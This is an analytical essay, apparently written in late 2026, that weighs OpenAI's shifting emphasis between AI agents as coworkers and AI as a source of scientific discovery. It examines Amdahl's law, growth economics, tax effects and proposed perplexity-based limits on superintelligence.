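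The blowup gives less support to the economic claim, because real fluids consist of molecules and the result has no immediate practical consequences. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote a few days before OpenAI's announcement that solving the problem would not transform weather or climate modelling. Tao (2026) also worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians value a hard problem partly for the methods they invent while working on it. Alpöge's AI-generated proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers, exists only as an enormous file of Lean code. Tao expects that mathematicians will need some time to digest it. Until they work out its strategy, they will get few new ideas from it.

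### A decade of research in a year

Mathematics is also the easiest field to speed up, because an agent needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answer. Most research includes steps that faster thinking does not shorten. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole runs faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Altman does not apply it in the essay, but it is a simple test of his claim about a decade's worth of research. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical case where AI does its share of the work 100 times faster than people do.

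| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Time for a decade of research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2 times | 5 years |
| 90% | about 9 times | 13 months |
| 99% | about 50 times | 10 weeks |
| 100% | 100 times | 5 weeks |

AI could therefore make it possible to do a decade of research in a year if it speeds up slightly more than 90% of the work. In this example, doing a decade of research in a month would be impossible even if AI sped up everything. Infinitely fast AI could make that possible only if the slow steps made up less than 1% of the original work.

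The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same steps in the same proportions. This may be too pessimistic, because a team with almost unlimited thinking time could plan its experiments better and run fewer of them. But the steps that remain slow will still take up most of the time. OpenAI likewise expects that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort, and computing power will matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

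In December 2026 Altman himself named computing power, drug trials and institutions as limits. Drug trials are slow because patients' bodies take time to respond. If trials take six of the ten years needed to develop a drug, answering every other question instantly would still leave a six-year wait. This limit affects the cures Altman promises more than it affects AI that improves AI, because those experiments run on computers.

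### Whether research is where the value lies

In March 2025, three months before Altman's essay came out, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed the economic importance of AI-made discoveries in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It names Altman among the industry leaders who expect too much from research and development, though it calls his position more moderate than others'.

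Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is the history of American growth. Output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.4 points of that, roughly a fifth, to research, split evenly between private and public. Extra equipment and other capital accounted for around half of the growth. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. They argue that if AI can do any job, most of the money will come from having it do the ordinary ones.

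They also doubt that AI will automate research first. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling toxic samples, operating instruments and directing long studies. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too.

The historical figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure what research contributed when researchers were scarce and expensive. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that could fully automate research would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. Productivity statistics also miss much of what people want from science. A cure for a cancer that mostly affects retired people would be worth a great deal to them but would barely change output per hour.

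The argument about skills holds up better. AI did advance in pure reasoning without first mastering ordinary office work. In 2026 it solved a Millennium problem while the best agent still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But Erdil and Barnett were writing about automating a researcher's whole job, and OpenAI's AI interns still need people to direct them.

Their objection to the self-improvement loop is that more thinking may not easily replace the computing power needed for experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. A value below 1 means that a shortage of one input holds back output however much there is of the other. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI calculates that a loop with that value would fizzle out before AI software became ten times more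 efficient. The essay acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so the objection casts doubt on the loop without refuting it.

Erdil later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to fully automate work, according to the notes to the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. He therefore has a commercial interest in broad automation, as Altman does in superintelligence.

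### How gentle a singularity can be

Some readers objected that the essay's title uses an exciting word without most of its meaning. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised "singularity" in 1993 as a term for the point at which minds greater than ours take control of events and people can no longer predict what comes next. In Altman's essay, the singularity "happens bit by bit", and people in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes.

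The newsletter article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats Altman's title as persuasion because it makes the effects of superintelligence sound manageable and even mundane. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince people that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be.

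The mathematics partly supports the complaint. Altman describes progress as a smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks like that from every point on it and never reaches infinity, so it contains no singularity, but the self-improvement loop could produce one. If the first improvement in AI takes twelve months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this long before then, but people would be unlikely to find the last few months gentle. Altman's calm description fits a loop in which discoveries get harder about as fast as AI gets better at making them.

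In his defence, Altman is describing how the change will feel, and his metaphor is compatible with it feeling gentle. He writes that humanity is past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. According to general relativity, someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special while crossing the event horizon, because the singularity lies further in.

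## How OpenAI's emphasis moves between workers and discovery

In September 2025 Altman published "Abundant Intelligence", an essay in which ordinary services and scientific discovery compete for the same computing power. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts, AI might find a cure for cancer, or it might tutor every student on Earth. If computing power stayed scarce, someone would have to choose between the two, so he wanted to build enough for both.

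A cure is a single discovery that everyone can use afterwards, while tutoring every student takes a vast number of competent teachers working at the same time at very low cost. The world has roughly 1.5 billion students, so 10 gigawatts comes to less than seven watts each, about what an LED bulb uses. Altman uses both examples to ask for more data centres.

Two months later OpenAI described two schools of thought about AI. One holds that AI is "normal technology", which will spread as the printing press and the internet did and give society time to adapt. The other expects superintelligence. OpenAI applied the first view to AI of roughly the current ability, including today's agents, and on that basis asked governments to add very few rules for it.

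### A policy for lost wages

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas for the move towards superintelligence. The paper, as quoted by europe.pub, defines superintelligence by comparing AI with the smartest AI-assisted humans. This definition is based on ability, which fits the account of superintelligence as a source of scientific discovery.

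Most of the remedies concern ordinary pay. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, a 32-hour working week and taxes related to automated labour. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, a commentary on the paper, interprets the fund and the discussion of taxes as a concession that the welfare state breaks down if labour income shrinks relative to capital.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and pay 30% in tax, while owners of capital earn 40 and pay 20%. The government collects 26. If AI cuts workers' earnings to 40 and raises owners' to 60, the government collects 24. Growth of about 8% would restore the tax revenue, but the economy would have to grow by 50% before workers together earned 60 again. Discoveries that speed up growth could therefore restore tax revenue long before they restored workers' earnings. A public wealth fund would give workers some of the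 income from capital.

A few million AI agents as good as a junior accountant would be enough to damage wages, so the damage could start long before AI outperforms the smartest humans. The definition of superintelligence is still relevant, since superintelligence could presumably do the accountant's job too.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI also proposed a network of AI-powered laboratories, in community colleges and hospitals as well as universities, to test hypotheses that AI generates. This assumes that AI will produce more ideas than existing laboratories can test.

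Twenty days later, Altman (2026) gave science a larger role in *Our principles*. He expected people with easy access to AI to improve everyone's quality of life, "especially with discovery of new science". He still thought governments might need new economic models to spread the gains.

### The June 2026 plan

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set three goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". The first goal belongs to OpenAI's account of AI as a source of scientific discovery. A personal AGI is closer to a coworker, and the economic goal covers both scientific progress and productivity.

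Their target for the automated researcher was weaker than the October 2025 target of a fully autonomous one. They wrote only that by March 2028 AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its staff. A large number of the research interns that OpenAI announced in September might meet this weaker target.

The same plan contains the sentence "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." Altman and Pachocki thought such a future would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and they expected people to keep deciding what is worth doing. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* treated the plan as a break from OpenAI's recent emphasis on more capable models.

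It is a smaller break than it looks, because the sentence rules out very little. Even the Charter covers only *most* valuable work, and a company can automate that much without automating everything. The sentence also fits awkwardly with the first goal, because choosing a question is a large part of research, and Altman and Pachocki want a system that will increasingly automate "the research process itself". They also expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, which would leave people less time to decide what is worth doing.

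### Seven statements compared

Altman's later statements came within a month. On 2 November he spoke at an oil industry conference in Abu Dhabi, which The Express Tribune covered in *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026). On 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The next day he appeared at re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports his remarks there, and Ifeng's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼* (2026) reports them at greater length.

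| Date and statement | Audience | On work | On discovery | What OpenAI wanted or announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, "Abundant Intelligence" | Readers of Altman's blog | AI might tutor every student | AI might find a cure for cancer | More computing power and money to pay for it |
| 6 April 2026, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* | Policymakers | Labour income may shrink | Laboratories should test AI's hypotheses | Responses to its policy ideas |
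| 26 April 2026, *Our principles* | The public | AI should do increasingly valuable tasks | New science will raise quality of life | Acceptance of its spending on computing power |
| 8 June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* | The public | Everyone should have a personal AGI | AI will do much of AI research | Wide use of AI, and an international body able to slow it down |
| 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi | The energy industry | AI can do many parts of white-collar jobs | AI is mostly smarter than the smartest scientists | Deals with an oil company and a technology group |
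| 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future* | Other AI labs and governments | AI enables new businesses | AI already speeds up discovery, but superintelligence needs limits | Shared safety standards |
| 1 December 2026, re:Invent | Cloud customers | Start-ups finish years of work quickly | The next models will help discover new science | More business through AWS |

All seven statements mention both work and discovery, so OpenAI never dropped one account for the other. Only the weight changes.

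### Whether coworkers come first

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI expects coworkers first and discoveries later, and talks about each as it gets close. Altman's 2021 timetable and the five-level scale put them in that order. The June plan's comparison with electricity follows a similar order, since electricity first gave households light and refrigeration and only later contributed to great advances in medicine.

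But "Reflections" already contained both accounts in January 2025. By late 2026, if Altman is right, the order of events had also partly reversed, because AI had become mostly smarter than the best scientists before it could do a whole office job. He told the Abu Dhabi audience that AI had begun the year mostly less smart than the smartest scientist and was now "mostly smarter than them". He was more cautious about white-collar jobs, saying that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts of that", according to The Express Tribune.

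In an interview released in July 2026, Altman divided AI products into chatbots, coding agents and a coming third stage of agents that work persistently, such as AI employees and coworkers, according to Qiezi (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*. An OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture two months earlier, so the first important discovery came before the full AI coworker.

The original order may still hold for economic effects, since companies already pay for agents and a new drug takes years to test. The dates of OpenAI's statements aren't enough to tell whether it will, because when the company talks about something depends on product launches and politics as well as on the technology.

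### Whether the audience matters

OpenAI might also tailor its message to its audience, emphasizing AI coworkers to buyers and scientific discovery to researchers and investors. When Dresser wrote to business customers in April 2026, she offered them AI coworkers. The policy paper from the same month focuses on wages and taxes, which governments can change.

Altman's talk at re:Invent is strong evidence against this. He told an audience of cloud customers that OpenAI's next class of models would be able to help discover new science, Deccan Chronicle reports. He added, according to Ifeng, that by 2027 people with good ideas who had learned to work well with AI would be able to build products or make remarkable scientific discoveries. At OpenAI's September developer conference, he had announced that the company now had an AI research intern (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*).

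OpenAI's actual offerings at re:Invent were more ordinary. OpenAI (2026) announced cybersecurity models, joint engineering support and credits for eligible AWS customers, and pointed them to Codex and to a service for building agents that keep track of longer tasks. OpenAI's emphasis may therefore depend more on the speaker than on the audience. Altman brings up science almost everywhere, while the people and pages that sell OpenAI's products focus mostly on agents. Seven statements and a few sales announcements are too few to be confident of this.

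Altman's conference remarks also reach people outside the room. Indian and Chinese outlets covered his Las Vegas appearance within a day, and any investor could read what he had told the cloud customers.

### Whether both accounts help to raise money

A less charitable explanation is that OpenAI needs enormous sums for computing power, and each account helps justify them. Agents bring in revenue now, and the promise of a larger reward from discoveries later makes it easier to defend spending that current revenue cannot cover. Altman admitted in April that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and attributed it to OpenAI's belief in universal prosperity.

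OpenAI has also described how it might earn money from discoveries. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'*, the company said it expected licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and prices tied to results as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery. For example, OpenAI might take a share of a new drug's sales instead of charging only for tokens. It added that it must commit to computing power years in advance.

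In a July 2026 podcast, Altman said he expected the income from running models for customers to pay for training new ones, even at modest profit margins, according to Long Yue in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He recalled that in early 2025 OpenAI had worried about whether revenue would keep up with its purchases of computing power. Under Altman's plan, revenue from ordinary work would fund the attempt to build superintelligence, so OpenAI has a financial reason to talk about both.

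The venture capital firm Foundation Capital argues in *Narrative power in the AI era* that talk of superintelligence helped Meta justify its spending and recruit researchers in June 2025, and that OpenAI quickly followed with "The Gentle Singularity". The chronology does not support the claim that OpenAI followed Meta, because Altman had written about superintelligence in "Reflections" five months earlier and OpenAI had published a proposal for governing it in 2023.

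Some of OpenAI's later actions are also hard to explain as fundraising. In November 2026 it published a measure of its models' progress that gives competitors a clearer view of where it stands. It has also asked for limits on its own product, which is an odd way to attract investors. A cynic could reply that a limit on every lab hurts OpenAI less than stopping alone, and that a limit without a number doesn't restrict it yet.

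None of this reveals Altman's motives. "Abundant Intelligence" is poor evidence of them, because he could have written it whether he sincerely believed both accounts or only wanted data centres. Choices about scarce resources are better evidence. According to Qiezi, Altman said in the July interview that OpenAI had shut down Sora, its video generator, because coding agents mattered more. That looks like a decision in favour of coworkers, but coding agents also do much of the work in OpenAI's own AI research.

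### "The Eternal Complement"

Two OpenAI employees, Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski, have tried to join the accounts in an essay called "The Eternal Complement". It came out on 1 October 2026 in *Intelligence Age*, a series OpenAI hosts for independent views, and does not represent the company's position.

Asirvatham and Mokski argue that new ideas and the capacity to carry them out are what economists call complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI员工长文*, a Chinese translation of most of their essay. They call the organisational part of that capacity "institutional intelligence", which includes law, finance, supply chains and administration. Galileo extended human sight with two lenses and a tube, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organisations in 14 countries.

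AI agents make it cheaper to carry out ideas, so at first good ideas and the judgement to choose among them become scarce. Once AI produces important ideas itself, there may be more of them than laboratories and factories can handle, and the shortage moves back to execution. A simple formula, which is not from the essay, reproduces this:

Y = √(I × E)

Y is output, I is the supply of ideas and E is the capacity to execute them.

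| Stage | I | E | Y | Gain from one more unit of I | Gain from one more unit of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agents make execution cheap | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.05 |
| AI also produces ideas | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.05 | 5 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how AI coworkers could make discoveries more valuable, and how a large increase in discoveries could then make the coworkers more valuable. OpenAI would not need to choose between describing AI as a coworker and describing it as a source of discovery.

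The severity of the second shortage depends on how much AI can work out before it needs new evidence. In a "civilization of depth", AI learns more from reasoning and existing data, and picks the few experiments worth doing. Mathematics is the obvious example. In a "civilization of width", nature is too complicated for that, and progress takes ever more experiments and equipment. Biology may be like this. Asirvatham and Mokski imagine a superintelligence that spends an afternoon designing experiments that take a century to run.

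The history they cite leans towards width. Research effort in the United States has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while the productivity of that research has fallen 41-fold. Dividing 23 by 41 gives about 0.56, so the larger research effort produces little more than half the growth that the smaller one did. Asirvatham and Mokski reply that better minds can also find cheaper ways to do things, and leave the question open.

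Office agents supply only some of the missing capacity, which weakens the attempt to join the accounts. They can manage a supply chain or fill in a permit application, but they can't grow cells faster or pour concrete. Altman made a similar point in Abu Dhabi, where he named physical power supply as the main bottleneck and said that "atoms are still atoms". Asirvatham and Mokski's second essay, *The future of the firm*, returns to the coworker account by discussing AI inside companies, "beneath, beside, and between us".

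### Limits on superintelligence

The proposal of 30 November 2026 would directly limit the superintelligence that OpenAI describes as a source of scientific discovery. Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on how far it may exceed people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

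For a shared measure they suggest perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed eight days earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options, and lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", so it could serve as the unit of intelligence that "Three Observations" lacked. But it does not measure how far a model exceeds a human scientist, and the proposed limits are supposed to be relative to people.

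In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a researcher at the testing organisation METR who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing AI. He preferred it to counting computing power, though, because much of AI's progress comes from using that power more efficiently.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." The criticism is harsh but understandable, because Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that on the same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced smaller but more specific steps. Anthropic was delaying the training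 of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

If labs adopted such limits, the coworker account would barely change, because a junior colleague does not have to be smarter than people. The discovery account would lose its most ambitious part, because doing a decade of research in a month is hard to reconcile with stopping at each threshold to prove that the safeguards work. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Even with the limits, AI would still make discoveries, since the models of 2026 had already solved famous problems in mathematics.

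A limit on perplexity might also restrain discovery less than its supporters expect. It would cap each model's capability but not how many copies a lab runs or for how long. A lab at the limit could spend its money on more agents, as OpenAI did when it set thousands of them to work on Navier–Stokes. If running more agents can partly make up for less capable models, both the discoveries and some of the danger would continue.

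A day after proposing limits, Altman told the audience at re:Invent that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He may believe that those models will fall below the first limit, or that OpenAI can show they are safe enough to exceed it. Nobody outside the company can check either possibility until OpenAI names a limit.
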